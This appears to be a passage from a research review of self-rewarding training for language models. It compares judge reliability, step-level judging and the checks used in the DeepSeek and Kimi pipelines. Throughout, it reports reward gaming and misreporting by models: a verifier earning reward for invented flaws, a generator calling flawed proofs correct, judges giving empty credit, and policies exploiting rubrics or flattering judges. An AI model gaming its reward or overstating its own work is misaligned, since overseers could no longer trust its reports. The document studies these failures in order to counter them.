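Suppose two versions label the same pairs. A shared false belief makes both wrong on 10% of pairs. On the rest, each version is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A single version then mislabels 28% of all pairs. The two agree on 71% of pairs, and keeping only those lowers the error rate to 19%. However, this filter removes none of the pairs affected by the false belief, so their share of the training data rises from 10% to 14%, which gives the shared mistake more influence.

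Training can also raise agreement between versions of a model without making that agreement more reliable. After CREAM's second round, successive versions ranked 92% of answer pairs in the same order, but accuracy in separate tests of ranking stayed below about 70%. If both figures held for the same pairs, each version would rank at least 30% of them wrongly. Since the two versions differ on only 8%, both would be wrong on at least 22%.

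Using different models as judges helps only if their errors stay different. When Zhou trained Qwen3-4B against its own verdicts, judges from three model families all came to accept 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted Qwen3-4B's answer before training. Accuracy did not rise during training.

### Judging one step of a solution at a time

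A score for a whole mathematical solution may not identify the step where the solution goes wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge individual steps instead. At each step, the model writes six continuations and compares them in pairs. The continuation that wins the most comparisons becomes the next step, and the best and worst continuations form a preference pair for step-level DPO training.

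In a preliminary test, GPT-4o's comparisons of steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32%. The method also relied heavily on other models before the loop began. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to divide 28,889 solutions into steps and to write explanations for about 4,200 comparisons. A separate model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of labelled reasoning steps, selected the steps to compare.

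The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over three rounds.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, single steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

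The averages make the differences look more reliable than they are. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems but count as much as the others. The late drop in the standard 72B loop comes almost entirely from six problems on these two tests. On the four larger benchmarks, judging single steps still looks modestly better than the standard loop. It raised the 72B model's accuracy by an average of 1.3 points over three rounds, compared with 0.2 for the standard loop. For the 7B model, the gains were about 2.6 and 0.9 points.

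The loop did not noticeably improve the judge here either; the initial training had already produced a good one. The 72B model judged about 95.6% of held-out comparisons correctly both before the first round and after the last. The 7B model's accuracy went from 92.8% to 92.2%.

### Newer models and longer runs

Larger models seem to benefit from more rounds. In the four-round comparison described earlier, the standard loop raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena-Hard score every round, while Llama 3.2 3B's length-corrected win rate peaked after one. But even a stronger model may not improve if its judge is too lenient. Zhou extended the GSM8K experiment to five rounds with three random seeds. The judge's pass rate stayed near 90%, while accuracy on 128 held-out questions changed by 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. After one round, the judge accepted correct answers only 6 percentage points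 more often than wrong ones, down from 31.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (November 2026) separates the harm done by bad labels from the harm added by the self-rewarding loop. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer safety-related questions and used GPT-5 to grade both the answers and the model's own verdicts on them. Under normal conditions, three rounds raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2% and the model's agreement with GPT-5's verdicts from 84.8% to 91.1%.

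Zhu and colleagues then reversed some of the correct labels. When initial agreement with GPT-5 fell to 80.6%, the loop gained just 0.3 points over three rounds, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3 points. Correcting some of the wrong labels instead raised the final share of good answers to 95.6%.

A second version of the experiment kept the judge frozen while the policy changed, to find out how much of the drop in answer quality came from feedback. Both versions had the same first round. The table shows how much further answer quality fell in the next two rounds.

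| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Policy judges itself | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

This is the clearest evidence that a self-rewarding loop can amplify its own errors. The same bad start did little further damage when the judge stayed fixed, much as fixed majority labels prevented collapse in the experiments on competition problems. However, the researchers reversed randomly chosen labels, and a model's natural mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern. The loop also became harmful at a different level of agreement for Llama-3.2-3B, so 80% agreement is not a general safety threshold.

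A frozen judge cannot get better at judging. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that keeps adapting its judge and reports the longest run of steady improvement among these studies. The system combines a challenger that sets tasks, a solver and a judge. Its scores rose in each of ten iterations, ending 9.47 points above the starting model on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 points above it on other tasks. Two earlier systems without this kind of judge training, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked at the second iteration and then declined.

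J-Zero's judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. One kind includes answers worse than the solver's current level. The other includes answers better than the solver could write in a single attempt, which the system obtains by working through subtasks. Removing the first kind lowered the final result by 0.97 points, and removing the second lowered it by 1.64. Extra work on an answer may give the judge information that a second opinion from the same model does not.

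### The runs side by side

The table lists the main runs. Scores are percentages, and the number in brackets after each best score is the round that produced it. "Corrected" means a win rate corrected for length.

| Source | Model | Task | Rounds | Labels | Start | Best round | Last round | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Instructions | 2 | Prompted judge | 9.9 | 20.4 (2) | 20.4 | GPT-4, uncorrected |
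| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama 3 8B | Instructions | 4 | Prompted judge | 25.5 | 35.5 (4) | 35.5 | GPT-4, corrected |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | Instructions | 4 | Judge trained on its own judgments | 25.5 | 39.4 (4) | 39.4 | GPT-4, corrected |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | Instructions | 2 | Prompted judge | 12.7 | 15.4 (1) | 14.1 | GPT-4, corrected |
| Same | Zephyr 7B | Instructions | 2 | DPO-implied reward and old pairs | 12.7 | 20.7 (2) | 20.7 | GPT-4, corrected |
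| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 3 | Prompted judge | 23.5 | 26.7 (1) | 24.0 | GPT-4, corrected |
| Same | Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 3 | Two signals that agree | 22.1 | 35.0 (3) | 35.0 | GPT-4, corrected |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 3 | Prompted judge | 89.9 | – | 92.2 | GPT-5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Questions and mathematics | 2 | Prompted judge | 80.2 | 77.6 (1) | 77.2 | Answer key |
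| Same | Llama 3 8B | Questions and mathematics | 5 | DPO-implied reward | 80.2 | 81.0 (1) | 68.6 | Answer key |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | Questions and mathematics | 5 | Implied reward, softened | 80.2 | 83.7 (3) | 82.7 | Answer key |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Mathematics | 3 | Judge of whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 (1) | 55.8 | Answer key |
| Same | Qwen2.5-Math 72B | Mathematics | 3 | Judge of single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 (3) | 60.6 | Answer key |

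Results differed by type of evaluation. Every run evaluated by a language model finished above its starting score, although the Mistral run with a prompted judge gained only half a point. None of the table's unmodified loops scored against an answer key finished above its start, but the standard loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not in the table, gained 1.2 points. The evaluators may share the self-judge's bias toward certain styles, or self-judging may improve helpfulness and presentation more than mathematical or factual accuracy. The human evaluation of the 70B run gives the second explanation some support, but it covered only 50 prompts.

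Few of these studies repeated a whole run with different random seeds, so a change of one or two points between rounds is weak evidence of a real difference. Scores can vary that much even for the same starting model. Before any preference training, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 23.52% in one of the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues and 22.06% in the other. The large falls, such as Llama 3's 12-point loss over five rounds, are much harder to attribute to noise.

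Most later results for the standard loop also come from researchers testing a replacement for it. They had more reason to tune their own method, and several gave it a length control that the baseline lacked. The standard loop did far better in the meta-rewarding experiments, where it had such a control, than on Mistral, where it did not. The later runs also used different starting models and prompts, so they test the general procedure but do not replicate the 70B experiment.

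Few of these studies include a comparison with random labels, which would help show how much the judge contributes. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) made that comparison for a single round of DPO. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points with labels from a strong judge and by 1.5 points with the model's own labels, and it fell by 0.1 points with random labels. On GSM8K, the self-judge's rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.2) with the strong judge's. Without a random-label comparison, a rising score could be due more to length limits, old preference data or outside help at the start than to the model's own labels.

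## What outside checks do large training pipelines add?

Developers of much larger models also train them on their own judgments. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, have described five such pipelines. Each adds something from outside the model, such as written criteria, problems with known answers or scores from human experts. These inputs differ in how much error they can correct. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors and exploitation.

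The table covers the four more recent pipelines. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer.

| Model | Who writes the answers | Who scores them | Outside information | How often the judge changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | The policy | K2 itself, acting as critic | Rubrics, preference data, checkable problems | Continuously |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) | A proof generator | A verifier built from the same model line | Expert scores | Once per iteration |
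| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | The policy | Programs where possible, judge models elsewhere | Known answers, rubrics | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Specialist models | Programs where possible, the specialist itself elsewhere | Known answers, rubrics, a few human annotations | Continuously |

### Written principles leave the verdict to the model

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives a model a fixed list of written principles to judge by. The model uses them to criticise or compare answers, and its judgements become the training signal. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credit Constitutional AI with pioneering this approach.

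DeepSeek adopted a version of self-rewarding training in December 2024. For requests that no program could check, DeepSeek-V3 supplied the feedback by voting on answers, guided by added principles. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls this self-rewarding and credits it with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but its description of the method gives no figures and no schedule for updating the judge.

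Shan and Shao write the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

People can choose the criteria $c_k$ and their weights $w_k$, but a model usually supplies each score $s$. Suppose a rubric for the nosebleed question gives one point for a clear instruction and three for correct medical advice. A judge model that wrongly treats tilting the head back as correct gives that advice 4 points, and gives 1 point to an equally clear answer that recommends leaning forward. The judge's error decides which answer wins, even though accuracy has the most weight. Changing the second criterion to "recommends leaning forward" reverses the scores because the rubric now contains the correct answer. However, someone has to know that answer and write it down for each prompt.

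Even then, the judge may misapply the criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a failure called "vacuous credit", in which judges give high scores on a criterion even though the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires.

Moonshot used such criteria to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then compares them in pairs as a critic. It uses three core criteria: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two further rules forbid tactics that could win over a judge: opening with praise for the user or the question, and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request. None of the core criteria covers whether an answer is true, so the incentive for accuracy has to come from another source, such as a separate model that Moonshot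 trained to flag claims the supplied text doesn't support.

Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may overstate its certainty because the rules discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single definite answer. A confident but wrong instruction to tilt the head back could rank above a correct answer that includes a caveat.

A rubric constrains a model much less if the model also writes it. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model earns part of its reward by meeting criteria it wrote itself, so it could earn that part by writing a few trivial ones. The method therefore also scores each answer against a rubric from an outside dataset.

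### Problems with known answers

An answer key can expose a mistake that the policy and the judge share, because the key comes from neither of them. In K2's training, known answers also help correct the judge. Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data to make it a judge, then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning with the policy's latest answers to checkable problems.

Suppose the policy starts to present wrong results with orderly working, as in the 17 × 24 example, and the critic accepts them. Checking against the answer key shows that those solutions are wrong, and the critic can learn to reject them. This requires training the critic on the policy's recent answers, because older ones would not show the new pattern.

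Moonshot expects this training to improve K2's judgment on requests that have no checkable answer, but it is uncertain whether the skill transfers. Practice on arithmetic may make a critic check each step of an argument more carefully, but it provides no information about topics such as nosebleeds. Moonshot doesn't compare K2's critic with one that stopped learning after fine-tuning. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public comparison site, after more than 3,000 blind votes. People evidently liked its answers, but the votes reflect the whole pipeline, and voters may share the critic's bias toward confident answers.

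*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends judge-based rewards to agents that write code, search for information or produce documents. Here, the judge's scores supplement verified results. For example, tests might show that a program works, while the judge grades how well it follows the user's instructions.

The protection this gives depends on the reward weights. If a working program earns 1 point and the judge can add at most 0.5, a failing program can never outscore a working one, but it could if the judge can add 2 points. Moonshot's description of these judges omits the weights, how often they change, and any comparison with training without the judges.

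Moonshot used several rubrics for different kinds of task, to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. This should help against tricks that depend on a rubric's wording. It does little about a judge's factual errors, which affect its scores under every rubric, much as copies of one policy can share a mistake in an ensemble reward. Moonshot used the older Kimi K2 as the checker for synthetic visual puzzles. K2 stayed fixed while the new model, K2.5, trained, but K2.5 started from a K2 checkpoint and may have inherited some of its mistakes.

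### Training the policy and the judge together

Of these pipelines, the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the closest to a self-rewarding loop. It trains models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. Rules and tests can score tasks that are easy to check. On other tasks, the model being trained scores its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its scoring.

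According to DeepSeek, this makes the scores highly robust and gives better results with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek does not explain exactly how it uses the annotations, though they probably serve as the correct scores for training the judge. It also gives no figures for the judge's accuracy and no comparison with a frozen or separate judge.

Such a comparison would be valuable because in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, an unreliable judge did far more damage when it changed with the policy than when it was frozen. However, their judge changed only as a side effect of training on answers, while DeepSeek trains the judging directly. A judge that changes with the policy could be better than a frozen one if the human annotations correct it often enough.

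However, a small set of annotations will often miss rare problems. Suppose the policy and judge share a mistake that affects one prompt in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 annotations has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, while a training run on a million prompts would include about 500.

DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model. The merged model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This stage replaced mixed reinforcement learning in the previous pipeline. It has no judge to exploit, but it also adds no new check on the specialists, so the merged model could inherit a flaw that one of them learned from judging its own answers.

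### Checking the judge's reasons

DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs contains the most thorough check on a judge. An answer key helps little with proofs, because many have no final answer to compare and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct result. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's flaws and then scores it.

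At first, the verifier's reward depended on its score and on following the required format. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To close this loophole, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

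$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis that gives the correct score but invents a flaw now receives no reward if the meta-verifier scores the analysis 0. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had used a similar second layer of judging, but without expert grades for the judgments.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Some of that gain could be inflation, because the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings. The verifier's scores stayed equally accurate, so the better analyses did not by themselves make the reward for a proof more reliable, though they were useful in other parts of the training.

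One was self-assessment. When the proof generator wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the generator's own, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

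The table assumes that the generator's written analysis gets full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't find a proof scores higher by reporting the failure than by claiming success. But its self-assessment counts as accurate if it matches the verifier's judgment, so a flawed proof that the verifier accepts can still earn 1.00 if the generator also calls it correct.

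Meta-verification also let the researchers label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof counts as correct. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

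Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent analyses have less than a 3% chance of all missing it. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, more analyses don't help, and the proof enters the next verifier's training data labeled "correct". In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but give no figures.

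The generator and the verifier that judged its outputs were also closely related. In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from its weights. They started the next verifier from a model that combined generation and verification skills. The verifier apparently stayed fixed while the generator trained, which may have limited the feedback between them.

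The best evidence that the verifier remained reliable comes from mathematicians who graded the final model's proofs for three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs. This evidence covers only 24 problems, including six from a Chinese olympiad. Without a comparison of final models trained with and without meta-verification, or with human labels throughout, it is unclear how much each check contributed.

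### Documented and undisclosed training

None of these accounts isolates the effect of self-judging on a finished model. The reports also don't document closed loops failing at scale, so they don't establish that developers add outside checks for that reason. The smaller experiments make that explanation plausible, but developers may add known answers and expert scores simply because they have them.

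Generalising from these pipelines to others is also risky. DeepSeek moved from its model's own votes in V3 to a jointly trained judge in V4, so one company's methods can change considerably in 18 months. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces Moonshot's newer model, which also learned general, coding and agent tasks through reinforcement learning, but that alone does not mean it judged its own answers as K2 did. For companies that publish less about their training, outsiders can only guess whether a model's own judgments play any part.
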